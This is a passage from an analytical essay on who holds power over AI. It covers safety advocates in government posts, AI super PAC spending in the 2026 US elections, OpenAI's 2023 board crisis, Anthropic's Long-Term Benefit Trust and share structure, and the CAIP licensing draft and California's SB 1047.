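Taking an official post can also restrict an advocate's public work. David Krueger, a computer scientist who was then a professor at Cambridge, initiated the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models and advises officials. He left in early 2024, after about six months. In an interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, Krueger said he left mainly because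 he could not continue his public outreach while he worked there, and because he thought the institute's research and safety testing were inadequate to the danger and provided "false assurances". He now runs Evitable, a campaign group that wants enforceable international limits on AI, and has suggested that the surest way to stop the race is to stop making advanced AI chips.

Krueger gave up speaking publicly but gained no veto, because the institute could test a model but not stop its release. His superiors could overrule him, and he evidently did not persuade them to do what he thought necessary. This is some evidence against the idea that the movement is taking over the state from within, though it is only one person's account. Less reassuringly, if government jobs drive out the advocates who insist on speaking publicly, those who remain will be content to work quietly, and the public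 will know less about what they believe.

The head of an authority with a veto would have far more power than Krueger had. That official could block a model without anyone else's agreement, at least until a court, a board or a minister intervened. Whoever appointed the official could normally dismiss them, unless the law protected the post. Legislators sometimes include that protection when they want a regulator to resist political pressure.

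### "We want laws, not posts"

Defenders often answer the charge of power-seeking by pointing out that advocates ask for laws rather than jobs. The strength of this answer depends on how much discretion the law gives the people who apply it.

The defence would hold for a law that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The official in charge would have to estimate the size of a run and compare it with the limit. A MIRI researcher and a venture capitalist doing that job should reach the same answer, apart from disputes about measurement. The advocates who proposed the limit would have had their influence before the legislature voted on it, and they would gain nothing further if a friend got the job.

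Suppose the law forbids the release of any model that poses an "unacceptable risk" and leaves the judgement to a director. One director might refuse a model over a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, while another might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance because of the medical research the model could speed up. Both would be applying the law in good faith, so the choice of director matters about as much as the law's wording.

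Many of the people qualified for the job come from the drafters' own circles, as with MIRI's draft treaty. According to Transformer, many of the best-known people in AI safety share donors and speak at effective altruism conferences. Hiring from the AI companies would not necessarily bring in outsiders either. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, a group that tests AI models, compared the situation to one in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. So even if an advocate who drafts such a law doesn't want a post, people from the same circle may end up with the power.

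Support for a veto is much wider than this circle. In May 2026 more than 60 allies of President Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, urged him in a letter to test and approve the most powerful models before their release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The letter is good evidence that effective altruists aren't the only people who want a gatekeeper. But wider support doesn't increase the number of people qualified to be one, so a mixed coalition could pass a law and still end up handing the technical decisions to a narrow group.

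Advocates could avoid the problem by asking only for fixed standards, but these go out of date. As developers learn to get more out of the same computing power, a compute ceiling that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. MIRI's draft treaty gives the Director-General an emergency power, which brings back the discretion that a fixed number was supposed to remove. Anyone who wants a rule to last ten years has a strong reason to make it flexible, and the effect of a flexible rule depends heavily on who applies it.

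### Campaign money in 2026

Advocates can use money to influence who writes the laws. A super PAC is a US campaign committee that can raise unlimited sums from individuals, unions and companies as long as it does not give the money to candidates. Two rival networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By October it had raised more than $140 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded it (Built In, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). Its advocacy group said in June that it had raised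 more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit connected with the network, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

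Donors alone decide how much to give and to which group, and nobody can vote them out. In that respect they are less accountable than the fellows, officials and politicians they hope to influence. Public pressure sometimes changes donors' decisions. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, according to Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026). But people can only object to donations they know about. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation.

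AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). More than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, while Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for both networks. In Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026), the Associated Press called the contest a "proxy battle" between two visions of AI policy.

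Bores came second for the nomination in June. Leading the Future had kept one author of an AI law out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned for AI safety rules. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and lost. During the campaign Bores warned that the attack would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Afterwards he said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Both could be right, since the spending could have drawn attention to AI and may well still frighten off state legislators who have no wealthy network to defend them.

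Public First and a smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, had mixed results elsewhere. The New York figure below comes from Stan, and the others from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending by groups that want stronger AI rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores | Bores lost |
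| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |

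The victories should not be credited to the money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night, and Evans and Buckhout might have lost anyway. Leading the Future put between $4 million and $5 million, depending on the count, behind the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she still lost. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance observers thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

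On 7 October, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to AI safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed, two Republicans and a Democrat. All three races were still too close to call the morning after the election.

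This is ordinary pressure politics, but it goes further than persuasion because the politician has to weigh a threat as well as an argument. The threat came from Guardrails Alliance, which, according to the news site Blavity, is led by two progressive organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, and backed by tech workers and labour unions. That is a broader base than the small circle some critics fear. Voters still had the final say, and a candidate who ignored the letter and won would owe the group nothing.

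### What winning an election allows

In November 2026, San Francisco elected Scott Wiener to Congress to succeed Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Wiener had written SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator. He beat Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

In the House, Wiener will be able to introduce bills, question witnesses and bargain over wording. He will not be able to stop a model on his own, because a bill has to pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature. His constituents can also remove him after two years. He has the clearest democratic authority of anyone discussed here, but an unelected licensing official could do far more to hold up an AI company.

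A win like Wiener's is weak evidence that the public approves of AI safety laws, because voters choose a whole candidate. Somebody who backed Wiener for his work on housing may not have known what his AI policy was. The Jerusalem Post's *Scott Wiener to take over Nancy Pelosi's House seat* presented the contest as one in which both candidates attacked Israel. In New York, NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) listed Israel, the appetite for younger leaders and big tech's role in elections as the issues that divided the party. Bores's loss there is also weak evidence that voters rejected AI safety laws, because the man who beat him had also promised to work on AI safety.

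Each ballot measure covers a single question, so its result is clearer. On the day Wiener won, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures, by Stan's count. Officials can fairly claim a mandate from those votes to refuse a data centre, but the votes are almost no evidence of who voters think should approve an AI model, or on what grounds.

Wiener doesn't need a separate mandate to vote on AI, because winning an election entitles a representative to vote on every subject that comes up, including those nobody mentioned during the campaign. Any bill he writes will also need support from colleagues whose voters have other priorities. He would be overreaching only if he claimed that San Francisco had endorsed a particular AI rule.

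A mandate matters more when an officeholder can act alone. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, urges people who fear AI to help elect a president who shares their fear, because a president could slow AI development without waiting for Congress. Herd expects every nominee to sound cautious about AI by the general election, so the real choice would come in the primaries. A reader replied that AI decides very few votes, citing polling in which AI was not among voters' top issues and 51% either did not care about the parties' positions on it or saw no difference between them. Herd conceded that few voters give AI much weight now, but thought this could change as suddenly as attitudes to COVID did in early 2020.

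If the plan succeeded before attitudes changed, voters who had chosen a president mainly for the economy could get a halt to AI development that they had not knowingly voted for. Presidents often make decisions that nobody discussed in the campaign, but usually because something unexpected has happened. A president who had intended all along to stop AI would not have that excuse. Herd does want campaigners to spread the warning widely. A candidate who openly promised to slow AI down, and won after opponents had attacked the promise, would have a much stronger mandate to carry it out.

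## Safety vetoes inside companies: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

Company directors can also act alone, and voters have no say in choosing them. In November 2023 four directors of OpenAI, two of them prominent in effective altruism, used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but he had his job back five days later. This was the closest test so far of what happens when people with safety concerns hold power over a leading AI company. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, instead has a trust that elects most of its board.

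### What OpenAI's directors could do

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, so investors could put in billions without gaining control. The directors owed their duty to "humanity" rather than to investors or employees, as Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* explains. Because they could dismiss the chief executive, they could in principle stop anything the company did. But they didn't approve each product. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

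Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) said all three had "deep ties" to effective altruism. Obsolete accepts this about Toner and McCauley, who both held leading positions in the movement's organisations, but not about D'Angelo. The main evidence of his ties was that he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's biggest donors, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. OpenAI had told a journalist that September that none of its directors were effective altruists, which is hard to believe of Toner or McCauley.

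The board chose its own new members. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had come with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. When he left in 2021, Toner, who had once worked for the foundation, joined the board. Three other directors left in 2023 and the board did not replace them, so four votes became enough to remove the chief executive.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman then resigned from the company. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

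Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Many had money at stake as well as loyalty, because the firing had derailed a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter. Sutskever testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

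That weekend, executives warned the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever's pre-trial deposition, Toner replied that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also said that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders, who would have taken over OpenAI, but the merger did not happen.

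Toner's reply follows from the duty she had accepted. A director who answers to humanity may conclude that a company should close, and OpenAI had adopted its unusual structure so that someone could. But her reply would have sounded like the fanaticism critics warn about to an employee who was about to lose a job and a fortune. The merger talks are harder to defend. If they had succeeded, a few directors would have put two of the leading AI companies under one management, drawn from a circle that some of those directors already belonged to.

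Altman returned under an agreement that OpenAI announced late on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. As concessions to the old directors, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and there would be an independent investigation.

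### How far it was about safety

For the investigation, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had removed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that they had the right to remove him, but that his conduct did not make it necessary. Altman then rejoined the board.

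WilmerHale worked for the new directors, who owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and the public has seen only OpenAI's summary of the review. Its verdict on Altman's conduct should therefore be treated with some caution. Its finding about safety has other support. Shear, whom the old board had appointed, said during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

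Toner gave a longer list of reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Taylor, by then the chair, cited WilmerHale's findings in response.

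The sworn testimony mostly supports the reason the board gave on the first day. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

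Toner also testified that Sutskever and Murati had supplied the documents behind the decision. This weakens the popular account that effective altruists staged a coup over science-fiction fears, because the complaint came from two of the company's most senior executives. Any board, whatever its outlook, might have had to consider it.

Safety mattered to the directors, but indirectly. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported. Directors who meet a few times a year can't oversee safety unless they can believe the chief executive. But the board was not trying to stop a model, so the episode is better evidence of how such people handle a confrontation than of how they would judge a release.

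### Poor judgement, or a power that others could undo

Semafor blamed the directors, describing effective altruists as "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms" and citing an early report that the board had not thought it needed lawyers or communications advisers. WilmerHale similarly criticized the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important people, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The directors had a long dossier but released almost nothing from it. Their first interim chief executive supported the decision in private while talking to Altman about his return.

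It's less clear that effective altruism explains these mistakes. Obsolete points out that Sutskever and D'Angelo, half of the people who voted to remove Altman, were senior executives at multi-billion-dollar companies they had helped to found. It seems unlikely that two inexperienced colleagues led them to disregard what they knew about how companies work. The episode fits Ngo's later doubts about the safety community's competence, but experienced executives made the same mistakes.

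Others concluded that the directors never had as much power as the documents gave them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to effective altruist causes, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world shouldn't rely on them. He had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, so he had reason to want such schemes to work. Obsolete likewise argues that OpenAI's structure could not withstand a charismatic founder backed by a company worth nearly $3 trillion.

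OpenAI's board kept all its legal powers, and no court or regulator overruled it, but the employees could leave and Microsoft could employ them to do much the same work. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with few people to run it. Anyone who uses a veto inside a company has to count on most of its staff staying afterwards, and OpenAI's staff had a strong financial reason to want the decision reversed.

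The board's veto did have some value, however. At several points that weekend, prediction markets put Altman's chance of returning below 50%. The directors also won an investigation that he might not have agreed to otherwise. If they had published their evidence on the Friday and secured Murati's support beforehand, some of the employees who signed the letter might have hesitated.

Both explanations are partly right, and the second matters more for a safety veto. A better-prepared board might have persuaded the staff that their chief executive was dishonest. It would have had a much harder time persuading them to give up the same money because a profitable model might be dangerous, especially if Microsoft was willing to finish the model. A public authority's order would bind Microsoft too, so employees could not avoid it by moving there. They and the investors would have to lobby the government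 to reverse the order, and they might well succeed.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it the right to elect a growing number of directors.

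Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, describes five classes of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains what each is for.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total |
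| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their share of the vote. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders lose this voting power once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Dario Amodei also votes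 the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic's trust has five seats. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", and each serves a one-year term. Trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Because Anthropic is among the most valuable companies on the market, a trustee could still own a little of it through an index fund, but that stake would be worth far less than what OpenAI's employees stood to lose.

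Anthropic's trust had four trustees in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

None of the trustees can order Anthropic to withhold a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company gives them no authority over daily management or strategy; they advise and choose directors. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. It would have to do this mainly through the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*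 (loops, 2026), the company must warn the trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Trustees who objected would need to persuade their directors or replace them, and the model could be released before they succeeded. By contrast, the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline with a single order in June 2026.

Even the trust's board majority has been fragile. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. loops found that the trust had still not filled the seat by 7 October, which left three directors it had chosen and three it had not, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Because Dario Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, he could have carried a vote against every trust-appointed director for more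 than four months. The trust could have ended that at any time by appointing one director.

### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust's share has no end date, but other people can change its terms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, says that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. The article calls this "a kind of failsafe" and says the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

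These are much the same kinds of people who defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic has given them a formal procedure, which is better than a weekend of threats to resign because it takes time and requires broad agreement. But it also means the trust can restrain the founders only while a large part of the company allows it. The employees would be voting on a restraint that might cost them a lot of money.

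Business partners could apply pressure too, although most of their shares carry no vote. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If directors held back a profitable model, Anthropic might therefore lose funding as well as sales.

Ordinary shareholders can do little against the founders and the trust together, and the public can do even less. Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. The trust's lawyers say that its terms can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Someone harmed by a model that the trustees' chosen directors had approved couldn't remove a trustee or make one answer questions.

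The trustees explain themselves a little. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of an annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until it attached the document to the share filing, a few weeks after loops had called for its publication and four days after the Journal had criticised the secrecy in its article. Outsiders can now check whether the trustees follow their own rules, but still can't do anything if they don't.

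In practice the trustees answer mainly to one another, and beyond that to the people who could rewrite the trust. This is partly deliberate, because trustees have to please anyone who can punish them, and the designers wanted to protect them from investors. But this protection also leaves the company as the strongest outside influence on them. In August 2026 one trustee, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company, but a trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to be, and a ban on holding stock doesn't remove that reason. Governments often make officials wait before they join a firm they have overseen.

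### Who gets a job that comes with a veto

People who want companies to be safer often propose giving the head of a safety team a veto over releases. But a company that knows the job comes with a veto may choose a different person for it, so imagining the current head of safety with the extra power may overstate the benefit.

Suppose ten of a company's models each have a dangerous flaw. A cautious expert without a veto notices eight of the flaws and persuades the company to fix four. A more agreeable person with a veto notices only three and blocks all three models. The company is safer with the expert, even without a veto. If the company would fix only two of the eight flaws, it would be safer with the person who has the veto. A veto is therefore most useful in a company that doesn't listen to its experts, but that company also has the strongest motive to appoint someone who won't use it.

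In 2023, the first trustees of Anthropic's trust included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny of RAND. Anthropic said then that the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees of October 2026 are eminent, but none is an AI safety researcher. The trust's safety specialists left during the same years that it gained its board majority. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

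There are more innocent explanations. Christiano left for a government job, and a trust with more power has good reason to recruit people who have run large institutions. Bernanke has managed a financial crisis, and that experience is closer to what OpenAI's directors lacked than another machine learning degree would be. The trustees also make the appointments themselves. But Anthropic can object when they consult it, and a company may only have to reject a few candidates before trustees stop proposing similar ones.

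The company also influences who joins the board. Because the trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq's rules don't require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust still has the final say over its own directors, but it would be easier to have confidence in its choice if an executive whom the directors oversee didn't help find candidates.

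A government that creates a veto would face the same problem on a larger scale. AI companies barely notice who runs an advisory office, but both they and safety groups would spend heavily to influence the choice of an official who could block models. A president who disliked the law could leave it in place and appoint someone who never blocked anything. Companies would have less influence over who looks for problems if they neither picked nor paid the outside evaluators, but someone would still have to appoint the official who decides what to do about those problems.

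## Two drafts from safety groups: a federal licensing bill and California's SB 1047

In 2024, AI safety groups wrote or sponsored two bills that show what kind of regulator they would design. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a federal licensing bill that no member of Congress introduced. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Critics often attacked the two together, although only the federal draft would have required a company to get permission before releasing a model.

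### CAIP's system of permits

CAIP began with a team of three and money from private donors and the Lightspeed Grants programme, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. It argued that a licence was needed because technology companies were deciding for themselves which AI was safe. "Nobody else has a veto", it wrote in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024).

CAIP announced its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in *Release* (2024). The act would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text section by section in *RTFB*. Systems trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations would have started in the lowest tier, with no restrictions. Above that figure, the developer would only have had to register its plans and test the system every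 month, whereas MIRI's later draft treaty would ban the training. If the system scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, it would have counted as high-concern and the developer would have had to stop training.

A high-concern system would need four permits, one each for the hardware, training, possessing the model's weights (the files that contain a trained model) and deployment. A company that substantially changed its model, or the group of people using it, would have to apply again. Specialised systems such as fraud detectors could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

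The agency would have had a year to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, and thirty months to set the conditions for deploying them. It would have had to consider whether a developer could prove mathematically that the system was safe, and whether the system was inherently unable to help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought no such system could pass at the time. This tier was therefore close to a ban, and the agency would have decided later which models it covered.

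### How the agency would judge an application

The agency would score each application against criteria it wrote itself and updated at least once a year. An applicant for a training permit would describe the most capable system it intended to build, explain why that was safe, and give a theory predicting how the system's abilities would develop. The applicant would also need a plan to halt if the predictions failed and safeguards against the model escaping during training. An applicant for a deployment permit would need evidence that the model reliably behaved as intended and a way to monitor it and shut it down. The agency would also consider whether the model could help with bioweapons or hacking, copy itself, or speed up AI research.

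These are sensible things to ask about, but the draft didn't say what score was good enough. The agency could also consider an applicant's "reputation". Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill, said this could lead to denying Elon Musk a permit or locking out newcomers. He also worried that a company could spend heavily on a model without being able to predict whether the agency would permit its release.

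The scoring mattered a lot for openly released models. The draft forbade automatic refusals and required the agency to weigh the benefits of open development fairly. But a company can't monitor or shut down a model once anyone can download it, and by Mowshowitz's count such a model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria. He thought that was the right result, but a developer of open models would reasonably have seen it as a ban.

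### Who would decide, and who could overrule them

The president would nominate the agency's administrator and the Senate would confirm the choice. The administrator would appoint human reviewers called "AI Judges". Three of them, picked at random, would review each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. A company that lost could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

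An agency that approves products can wrongly approve a harmful one or wrongly refuse a safe one. Mowshowitz complained that the appeals in CAIP's bill mostly guarded against wrongful refusals, since they gave the company several chances to win, even though the bill's main concern was wrongful approvals. Jules Robins, another supporter who read the text, pointed out that a second official would have legal standing to contest decisions in which the agency's head had not been cautious enough. Still, people trying to seize control of an industry would be unlikely to give it so many chances to reverse their decisions.

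After a refusal, a company could have asked a judge whether it had met the agency's standard, but challenging the agency's rules would have been much harder. New federal rules often have to wait 60 days so that Congress can review them. The administrator could have skipped the wait on grounds of major security risk, although Congress could still have rejected the rule afterwards. If Congress did reject it, the agency could have changed one important threshold or penalty by 20% and reissued it as a new rule. Mowshowitz called this "shenanigans" and wanted it removed. If the agency made its criteria stricter, a court could have set the change aside only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the administrator had exceeded their authority.

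The emergency powers were even broader. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve any extension. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier development. Developers who defied an emergency order would face 10 to 25 years in prison.

The administrator could also have acted before the president did, though the two sides disagreed about how long those powers would last. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, put the period at six months. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Even two months is a long time for one appointed official to shut down an industry.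 MIRI's Director-General could change thresholds without the council's approval for half that long.

The conflict-of-interest rules were strict but one-sided. Senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. CAIP evidently wanted to prevent companies from capturing the regulator. The restrictions that Mowshowitz lists would not have stopped anyone from moving straight from an AI safety group to the agency. They would also have excluded many of the engineers who know most about frontier models, making it more likely that advocates filled the senior posts. A waiting period for people from advocacy groups would have been a small concession for CAIP and would have answered some of its critics.

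### The objections to CAIP's draft, and the end of the group

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft "abjectly unconstitutional" prior restraint. Chilson called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career, and a "jobs program for doomers". He also objected that the agency would be funded by its own fees and fines, which would give it a reason to impose them and would weaken Congress's control of its budget.

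Some of the dispute was about what the draft covered. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and Green-Lowe replied that the bill exempted weather models. According to Mowshowitz, weather forecasting was on the list for the fast-track form, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption. Chilson also said that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe called this false on the grounds that such projects would pay no application fees and regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point settles whether the projects would have to track users.

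Chilson was wrong to call the agency unaccountable, since elected politicians would choose its head and courts could reverse its refusals. But he was right that the drafters had tried to protect its rules from Congress and the courts. Mowshowitz's defence was that Congress is too slow to keep up with AI, and that a president must be able to stop a dangerous project in a real emergency. That is a good argument for letting an agency act quickly, but not for making its rules so hard to reverse once the danger has passed.

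CAIP rewrote the bill the following year. *Model Legislation* (2025) would make permits depend on audits by independent private firms but keep the emergency powers. Within weeks the group had run out of money. It laid off most of its staff and ceased most operations as of June 2025.

A former employee gives several reasons in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. CAIP hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lost two members of its founding team early. The former employee also thinks donors hold advocacy to too high a standard, and estimates that advocacy receives less than 3% of AI safety funding. CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, in one case to expand the powers of a safety office. Chilson described the movement as having hundreds of millions of dollars behind it, but it did not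 provide the $150,000 a month that CAIP needed to restart. Donors may have doubted the group's competence rather than its aims, but either way it is hard to see CAIP's bill as the agreed plan of a rich and coordinated movement.

### SB 1047: from a division to a board

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it or help write it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for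 Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

Early versions created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would issue guidance and update the definition of a covered model. In the version on LegiPlex, a developer did not need the division's permission to start training. It decided for itself beforehand whether its model was safe enough to escape most of the bill's duties, and it might face a lawsuit if it judged wrongly. Chilson wrote that the division, "likely staffed with E.A.-influenced AI doomers", could block a research proposal entirely, but the bill gave it no such power.

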